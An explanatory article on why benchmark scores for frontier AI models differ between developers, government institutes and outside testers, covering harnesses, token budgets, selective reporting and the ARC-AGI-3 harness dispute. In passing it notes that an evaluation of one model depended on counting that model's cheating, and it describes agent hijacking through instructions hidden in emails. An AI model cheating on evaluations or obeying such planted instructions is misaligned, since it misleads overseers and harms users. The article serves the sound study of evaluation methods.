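# Comparing the capabilities of frontier AI models that were tested in different ways

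## What a benchmark score measures and what a comparison claims

Companies, governments and independent researchers measure what AI models can do by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 198 multiple-choice science questions scored by the percentage a model gets right. It is hard to compare two models just by looking up their scores, because testers choose different models and benchmarks and use different software and budgets. They can reach different conclusions even about the same model.

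DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government, put it about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, put the gap at roughly three to six months. CAISI added that, judged by the developer's published scores, the model would look about as capable as American models that were then two months old. These figures all describe the same model, so either someone made a mistake or the figures are answers to different questions. To find out which, we need to know what a score measures.

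### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from an issue filed with a popular Python project, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro solves 80.6% of the problems, while CAISI got 74% for the same model.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To fix anything, it needs software that shows it the problem, lets it open files and run commands, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. This software is called the harness, or scaffold. DeepSeek wrote its own, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, and capped each attempt at 500 steps. CAISI used a ready-made agent from a testing toolkit called Inspect. The tests also differed in their token budget, which limits how much text the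 model may read and write during a task (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). CAISI set the budget at 500,000 tokens by its own weighted count. DeepSeek instead limited the text in the model's view at any one time to 512,000 tokens.

CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and budget. The 74% and 80.6% scores could both be correct, because a score depends on the combination of model, harness, token budget, tasks and scoring rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes a test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together".

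A comparison also needs to specify each model's mode and harness. V4 Pro has three modes that reason for different amounts before answering, and they score 31.7%, 94.0% and 95.2% on a mathematics contest from February 2026. On the programming problems, their scores span only seven points. Changing the harness alone can shift SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

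Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 programming problems when it tested two of its models, because of infrastructure trouble. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro scored 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, but about 72% on a verified subset of it. If a table lists either number simply as "Terminal-Bench", readers can't tell which set of tasks it covers.

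Faulty scoring can distort a result more than any of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce research results. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes and with a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%.

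Even when nothing is broken, honest testers can publish different scores for the same agent on the same task because they count attempts differently. Suppose the agent passes 75% of the time when given one attempt. If it gets three independent attempts and any success counts, it passes 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). If all three attempts must succeed, it passes 42% of the time (0.75³).

Different testers can still get consistent scores. They mostly agree on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, which involves no tools and hardly any harness. DeepSeek reports 90.1% for V4 Pro, and CAISI found 90%. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, it found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. The setup around the model matters most when the model has to act over many steps, and unfortunately those are also the tasks whose results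 interest people most.

### Capability and performance

Few people care about a combination of harness and budget for its own sake. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file taxes or teach children, and don't really care how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. That ability has to be inferred from the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that people present benchmark results as direct measurements, even though the results already presuppose some theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

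In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and set out the steps by which a benchmark score comes to support a claim about ability. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly, and the score is then used to support a claim about reasoning. The inference can fail at any step. A model might get a problem wrong because it misread the English or slipped in the arithmetic, and neither is quite what the benchmark was meant to test. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing one wanted to measure. Only about half of the benchmarks in the review came with any argument for their construct validity.

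Capability is what a model can do at its best, and performance is how it did in one test. The distinction comes from linguistics and cognitive science, where Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965 under the names competence and performance. A model can do well on a test without having the capability being tested, or have the capability and still do badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who cheats and passes without understanding anything, and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

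A poorly elicited AI model is like the nervous student. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget and settings. For example, when DeepSeek tested V4 Pro's strongest mode on mathematics, it told the model to prove its answer rigorously instead of making the usual request to reason step by step. Without such effort, a low score may mean very little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Anthropic's engineers consider a score of zero over many attempts to be most often a sign of a broken task.

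A model can score well on a benchmark because the test questions or answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. GSM8K is the standard example. Scores drop significantly on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests that some of the originals were in the models' training data. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks the tester keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. One example is CAISI's PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. However, keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

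A high score can overstate a model's capability and a low score can understate it, but success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model solves uncontaminated tasks often enough to rule out luck, it can solve them. Failure shows only that the model didn't solve them with the harness, budget and prompt used in that test.

Some researchers use "capability" in a more ambitious sense. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines it as a latent property, one that nobody observes directly, which "explains and predicts success across tasks". On this view a percentage can't be a capability unless one also knows how hard the tasks were, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) states outright. For example, in CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems and 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges (CAISI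 estimated the second figure from part of the set). These scores don't show that the model is three times as good at mathematics as at hacking, because the hacking challenges may simply be harder.

### Four kinds of claim

"Model A is better than model B" can mean several things, and they don't all need the same evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks authors to state the intended interpretation, the testing procedure and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability. Most comparisons of AI models make one of four claims.

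The most modest claim is that model A beats model B on a particular task. Supporting it requires the same questions, comparable conditions and a difference too large to be chance. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 73%. Both had the same harness and budget, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but one point is only five problems out of 500, and a rerun could easily reverse it. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even when conditions match, evaluators still need to rule out leaked questions, faulty tests and chance.

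This claim also fails when the benchmark has become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-5.5 gets 100% on the mathematics set and V4 Pro gets 97%, but those two scores don't show how much better GPT-5.5 is. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks for this problem, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated or showed signs of it. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says most benchmarks last for months, and the really good ones for a year or two.

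The claim that A is more capable overall is much bigger. It needs a broad capability suite, a set of benchmarks from several domains whose results the tester combines into one measure. CAISI's suite has nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wins on five benchmarks and V4 Pro on four, but on CAISI's combined scale Opus 4.6 scores 999 and V4 Pro 800, which means Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

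The two readings differ partly because three of V4 Pro's four wins are in mathematics, by margins of one to five points, and CAISI weights each domain equally, so the three together make up a fifth of the total. V4 Pro's losses include 17 points on abstract reasoning and 16 on PortBench. A buyer who mainly wanted a mathematics tutor could reasonably give mathematics more weight. An overall score always depends on the choice of tasks and weights, and a developer who picks the benchmarks after seeing the results can strongly influence it. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance.

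To compare models' overall capability, evaluators have to consider whether a single benchmark could stand in for the rest, and choose whether to combine scores using averages, rankings or votes. When models have taken different tests, evaluators also have to place them on one scale. CAISI did this with item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations.

To say that A is N months ahead, one needs all of the above plus earlier models with known release dates, which allow a gap in scores to be converted into months. DeepSeek did this by bracketing V4 Pro, which on standard reasoning benchmarks did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI fitted a statistical model to data on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some of them non-public, and estimated the lag from the trend. The two used different tasks and reference models, so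 it is not surprising that their estimates differed. The figure also depends on how fast the leading models were improving, since the same gap in capability opens in fewer months when progress is quick. Any problem with a claim about overall capability carries over into the estimate in months, where it is harder to see.

A claim that a model can or cannot do something dangerous or valuable on its own is about that model only, not how it compares with another. A model may be eight months behind and still able to do the task in question, or lead every ranking and still be unable to do it. The relevant evidence is an autonomy test, in which a model works alone through a long task of many steps. One example is MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that Epoch AI developed with METR, a US non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks.

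Claiming that a model can do a task requires different evidence from claiming that it cannot. A clean demonstration is strong evidence that it can, though it matters how often the model succeeds. An attacker who can retry may need only one success in twenty, while a company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to work nearly every time. How well a failed test supports the claim that a model cannot do a task depends on how well the tester elicited the model's abilities. A tester who gave the model a poor harness and a small budget has not shown that a determined user with a better harness would also fail. The steps relevant to these claims are measuring how long a task a model can complete by itself and working out what autonomy tests and broad suites each establish.

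*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported finding about a capability is not enough to show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. Somebody also has to check whether the score predicts what happens when people use the model. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists this check under criterion validity, the agreement of a test with some outside standard. For the most alarming claims, that standard may not exist. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighs the evidence on properties such as situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in). It does not assess criterion validity because there is no established gold-standard measure of these properties to check a test against.

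## Who tests the models and what they publish

A single model can have scores from its developer, a government institute, a non-profit and half a dozen websites, all working under different terms. For any score, it helps to know who chose the benchmarks, what access the tester had, which version of the model they ran, what they were free to publish, and what interest they had in the result.

### Developers

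A model's developer has the best access to it and can test any version for as long as it likes. The developer also picks the benchmarks and sells the model. It usually publishes results on a launch page written for customers and in a system card, a much longer document on the model's capabilities and risks.

Launch pages are advertising, and their comparisons can mislead even when every number is right. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claims that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 for most purposes and is 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. Because the two claims use different models for comparison, they don't show how the cost of Opus 5.5 compares with that of Fable 5.1. OpenAI doesn't run the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but it chose to include a result from it on the launch page for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored within one point of Fable 5 on the index, in 61%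 less time and at roughly half the estimated cost.

System cards contain more bad news. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison and got worse at handling long conversations about tracking and surveillance. The version tested can also vary within a system card. To test how well the model could plan a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training instead of the version customers get.

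Outside testers can often reproduce the scores that developers publish, as Epoch AI found with GPQA. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model released that June, reproduced the developer's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics contest. The scores that developers leave out are a bigger concern.

### Outside evaluators under agreement

Some organisations test models before release by agreement with the developer, which decides what they see and for how long. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on these terms. OpenAI supplied the final version and a second version it called "railfree", let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and sent a guide to OpenAI's harness. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the evaluation.

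METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says that it did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also considered its main measurement unreliable, because it depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR's overall judgement therefore relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so that judgement is less independent of OpenAI than it appears.

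METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and had ten business days of access through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The evaluation doesn't show how the model ranks against GPT-6 Astra.

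Ten business days is generous by past standards. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three working days for UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6 and three weeks for METR with GPT-5. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. An AI model compiled this list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

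When testers get early access to a model, the version released to the public may differ from the one they tested. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model taken during its development.

At least one company, Anthropic, loosened its publication terms for outside evaluators in October 2026. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, to which METR can publicly object. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need its approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants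 s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators must not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially, though Anthropic still chooses them.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) and could remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

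An evaluator with close access can still be critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used some non-public material to examine Anthropic's case that the risk was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and tokens from the companies and presumably wants to keep receiving them. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and labels 12 of the 15 model reports "partnership". The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without company involvement. METR can also test American models after their public release, as it did for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Testing after release means the evaluator doesn't see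 the model early, but it leaves the developer with much less to approve.

### Government institutes

CAISI chooses its own benchmarks, some public and some private. It downloaded the weights (the model's parameters) of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran both models on its own servers. It accessed the American models through cloud APIs, with some safeguards switched off for the capability tests, an arrangement ordinary customers can't get.

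CAISI publishes its settings in unusual detail, including the token budgets, the type of chip and the numerical precision of the weights. It also publishes the custom mathematics prompt it took from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore repeat the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2, but people outside CAISI cannot repeat the results on the private PortBench or rerun the special versions of the American models.

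CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its main charts compare American models with Chinese ones. The US government is competing with China over AI, so CAISI has an interest in the results. That is a good reason to want other testers to confirm its scores, though it isn't evidence that the scores are biased.

UK AISI mostly works by voluntary agreement, and some of its findings appear in developers' system cards. It ran its first joint pre-release test with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the two institutes compared it with the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models. In July 2026 they worked together again on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

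Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself under the EU's AI Act. It can do this when a company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through an API or to the source code, appoint independent experts to do the testing, and fine a company that refuses access.

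### China's testers

Several Chinese organisations test American models alongside Chinese ones, and some also build models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, runs OpenCompass, an open-source testing toolkit with public leaderboards. OpenCompass can test models, including GPT and Claude, through their APIs, or run open-weight models directly. The laboratory also trains the Intern family of models, so it ranks its own models alongside its competitors'.

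The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also develops models and runs an evaluation project, FlagEval. In December 2024, it published FlagEval results for more than 100 Chinese and foreign models, both open and commercial.

SuperCLUE, which grew out of a group building Chinese-language benchmarks, ranks Chinese and American models on questions in Chinese. Its original 2023 design combined users' votes, open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions. An American model may rank low partly because its Chinese is weaker. The ranking is useful to someone buying a model for use in Chinese, but it doesn't establish whether the model is weaker at reasoning.

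The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does much of its testing to check whether Chinese companies' models and products meet industry standards that it helps to write. A pass shows customers that a product meets the standard, but it gives little indication of how far the product is ahead of or behind others.

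Two Chinese organisations have assessed models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of Chinese and American models, covering areas such as hacking, biological weapons and self-replication, and judged that none had crossed its red lines. That November Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a risk monitoring platform with results for 50 models from 15 companies, some of them American. Concordia AI runs capability and safety benchmarks and combines the results into a risk index.

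American developers don't give Chinese testers the early access that CAISI gets, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Chinese testers mostly have to use the public versions with their safeguards on. If a model refuses a hacking task because of those safeguards, a Chinese tester may record a failure on a task that CAISI records as a success because it tested with some safeguards off.

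### Leaderboards and research groups

Independent groups such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis choose their own benchmarks and generally test the public version of a model, so they don't need a developer's approval to publish. They can still have ties to developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's advanced mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems.

Even on a public leaderboard, it's important to check which version of a model was tested. LMArena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena rank, but that rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation that people couldn't download.

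### Getting the same result in different countries

In late 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tried to get matching scores for the model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used public benchmarks and accepted that some were probably saturated, because it wanted to study the testing rather than the model.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The cause was not clear from the percentages alone, so the teams shared code and output logs and read transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and the way the software extracted its final answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while the UK had 94.8%.

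The second disagreement was deliberate. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams wrote different prompts:

| Team | Prompt | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| UK | no examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| Singapore | four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |

F1 combines how much of the right answer the model gave with how much of its answer was right. The US and UK scores for the same model on the same benchmark differ by 9.4 points. In CAISI's tests, the scores of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by less than that on six of nine benchmarks.

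The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has since run two more exercises. Its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers tests of agents on data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China isn't a member, so the network has no testing exercise shared by the US and China, the countries whose models people most want to compare.

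### Reporting standards

If testers all reported the same details, fewer disagreements would need a joint investigation. The network published its first guidance in July 2026, building on a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they start, and to record each change to a prompt or scoring rule, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It calls for identical scoring across models but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

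The guidance leaves out agent tests and the interpretation of results, where most of the arguments happen. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same page summarises a Canadian proposal for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for details that would help someone misuse a model or would leak test questions into training data. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. These standards are all voluntary, so for now readers have to piece together the record of a score themselves. The table shows what to record, using GLM-5.2's result on PortBench as the example.

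| What to record | GLM-5.2's 41.7% on PortBench |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test, and where the number first appeared | CAISI, in its own report of July 2026 |
| Model version, reasoning mode and how the tester reached it | Downloaded weights at reduced precision (FP8), maximum thinking, on CAISI's servers |
| Benchmark version, and whether the tasks are public | CAISI's own benchmark, not public |
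| Harness, token budget and number of attempts | Inspect's ReAct agent, one million weighted tokens; number of attempts not given |
| Scoring rule and uncertainty | Highest percentage of hidden test cases passed, ±4.5 |
| Safeguards during the test | The model's own safeguards active |
| Who chose the benchmark | CAISI |
| Who could edit, approve or redact the result | No role for Z.ai mentioned |
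| The tester's interest | US government body comparing American and Chinese models |

An empty cell is worth keeping in the record because it marks a test detail that is unknown. If two scores differ by six points and the token budget for one of them is unknown, the budget could explain the whole difference.

### Scores that nobody published

Comparison tables usually have gaps, and the missing scores are more likely to be bad ones, because a developer normally sees its results before deciding which to publish and has an incentive to publish the good ones. Averaging only the published scores can therefore overstate how well a model did.

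CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 show how much the choice of published benchmarks can matter. If Z.ai had published only the five mathematics and science benchmarks, the two models would look practically equal, with GLM-5.2 averaging 91.6% and Opus 4.8 averaging 92.1%. On the four programming and hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.2 averages 44.4% and Opus 4.8 averages 58.6%. Over all nine, the gap is 6.6 points. Someone who assumed that the models were as close on the four missing benchmarks as on the five published ones would be wrong by about 14 points per benchmark, on average.

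Z.ai published coding results that placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no hacking results, and CAISI found the model well behind the best American models in that area. Z.ai also published nothing on agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over the model, though CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably resists this better than other open-weight models. A developer may leave a test out for reasons other than a poor result, such as because it never ran the test, because the test was expensive, or because its customers don't ask about it.

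Companies can also choose which scores to report before they compile a table of results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score will usually overstate how well its model performs, even though it reports the score accurately.

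The best comparison comes from a tester who committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand and ran all of them on both models. Without such a tester, it's safer to compare the models only on the benchmarks they share and to say which areas have no scores.

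## Bringing two scores to the same test conditions

The records of two scores often show that the models were tested under different conditions. Before comparing the scores, an evaluator has to check each condition: model version and numerical precision, reasoning setting, prompt, harness and tools, token budget, number of attempts, scoring rule, and safeguards. If a condition differs, the evaluator can rerun one of the models to match the other or estimate how much the difference affects the scores. If neither is possible, the scores don't show which model is better.

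### Model version and precision

Developers often update a model while barely changing its name. ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its *Results* with a score of 72.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A version listed five weeks later scores 78.1%, and its name differs only by a "1017" at the end. If a table drops that suffix, readers may think the same model got two scores because it was tested differently.

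Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each of a model's parameters. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, partly to confirm that the lower precision had not made the model significantly less accurate.

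This check can catch a broken setup, but it can't detect small losses in performance. One of the two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions, and GLM-5.2's score on it has a standard error of two points (roughly the error to expect from chance). A loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. CAISI also warns that testing the model through Z.ai's API or another host may give different results.

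### Reasoning setting and prompt

Most leading models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without giving them instructions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it. Because the testing window was short, ARC Prize ran the model only at "high" effort and not at "max". GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at "max" and 54.8% at "high". Comparing both models at "high" therefore shrinks Astra's lead from about 33 points to about 25. The comparison is still rough, because each company decides for itself what "high" means.

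Prompts matter most when they affect how a model presents its answer. The mathematics prompt that CAISI took from Z.ai asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level in a fixed format, and gives no hints about mathematics. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 averages 97.3% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, against 96.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 would have scored around 87% to 92% without it, and readers would have concluded that it was clearly worse at mathematics. If a model's working is right but the grader marks the answer wrong, the prompt or the answer format is the first thing to check.

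### One model in two harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

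OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old messages (compaction) instead of dropping them. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning setting (costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

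| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
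| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at "max", the gap is about 36 points. The choice of reasoning setting moves the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness and by about three under the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator can't correct for a different harness by adding a fixed number of points. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

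TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a mismatched comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% soon spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. On the standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points, which is still a very large improvement but well below the 92 points implied by the published comparison.

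Tools can change a result too. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A common harness or each developer's own

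The best argument for a common harness is that a clever one can account for much of a model's score, so a comparison that allowed such harnesses would partly measure the skill of the engineers who built them. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible into its "Human Intelligence Harness", which its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3% on the public games. The harness reached that score within weeks of the benchmark's launch, when the best models were scoring below 1% on the official test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness handmade for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

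OpenAI argues that a generic harness can also be unfair. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning, and its products work the same way. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions few customers will use. A shared interface can also suit some companies' models better than others'. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already had.

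François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would rule out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that every API customer can use and that the developer didn't create for the benchmark. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue", since each company's settings differ, but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

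This seems a sensible place to draw the line, and the Provider Adapter falls on the permitted side. The objection about hand-made harnesses doesn't apply to it, because keeping reasoning and summarising old messages are useful for almost any long task. But the parity problem remains. If one company's model does better because it has better memory features, that doesn't matter to someone buying the whole product, but it matters more to a buyer who plans to run the model in their own software, or to a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself has improved.

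ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, so readers have to check which kind each score is. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in the same column. Opus 5's score is from July, when ARC Prize tested every model with one standard setup, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

### Token budget, attempts and scoring rule

When a budget is too small, a model reaches the limit on tasks it might have finished with a larger one. The logs record which attempts ended at the limit, and a tester should report how many did.

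Two token budgets of the same size can allow different amounts of work, depending on what they count. CAISI counts each token the model writes as 1, counts each new token it reads as 0.23, and adds 0.02 for every token it reads, whether new or repeated. Repeats add up because an agent typically rereads its history at every step. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones, and reads 20 million in total, it uses 692,000 weighted tokens (200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000), and more than half of these come from the 0.02 added for every token read. A harness that summarises old messages would reduce rereading and leave much more of the same budget for new work.

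A budget in dollars favours cheap models. At the list prices that TNW and CAISI give, $100 buys two million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra and almost 29 million from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A buyer may well want to compare what each model can do for $100, but a researcher interested in the models themselves would probably prefer to give each model the same number of tokens. It's also better to record a test's actual cost than its official limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet all 12 of Astra's runs in the table cost more.

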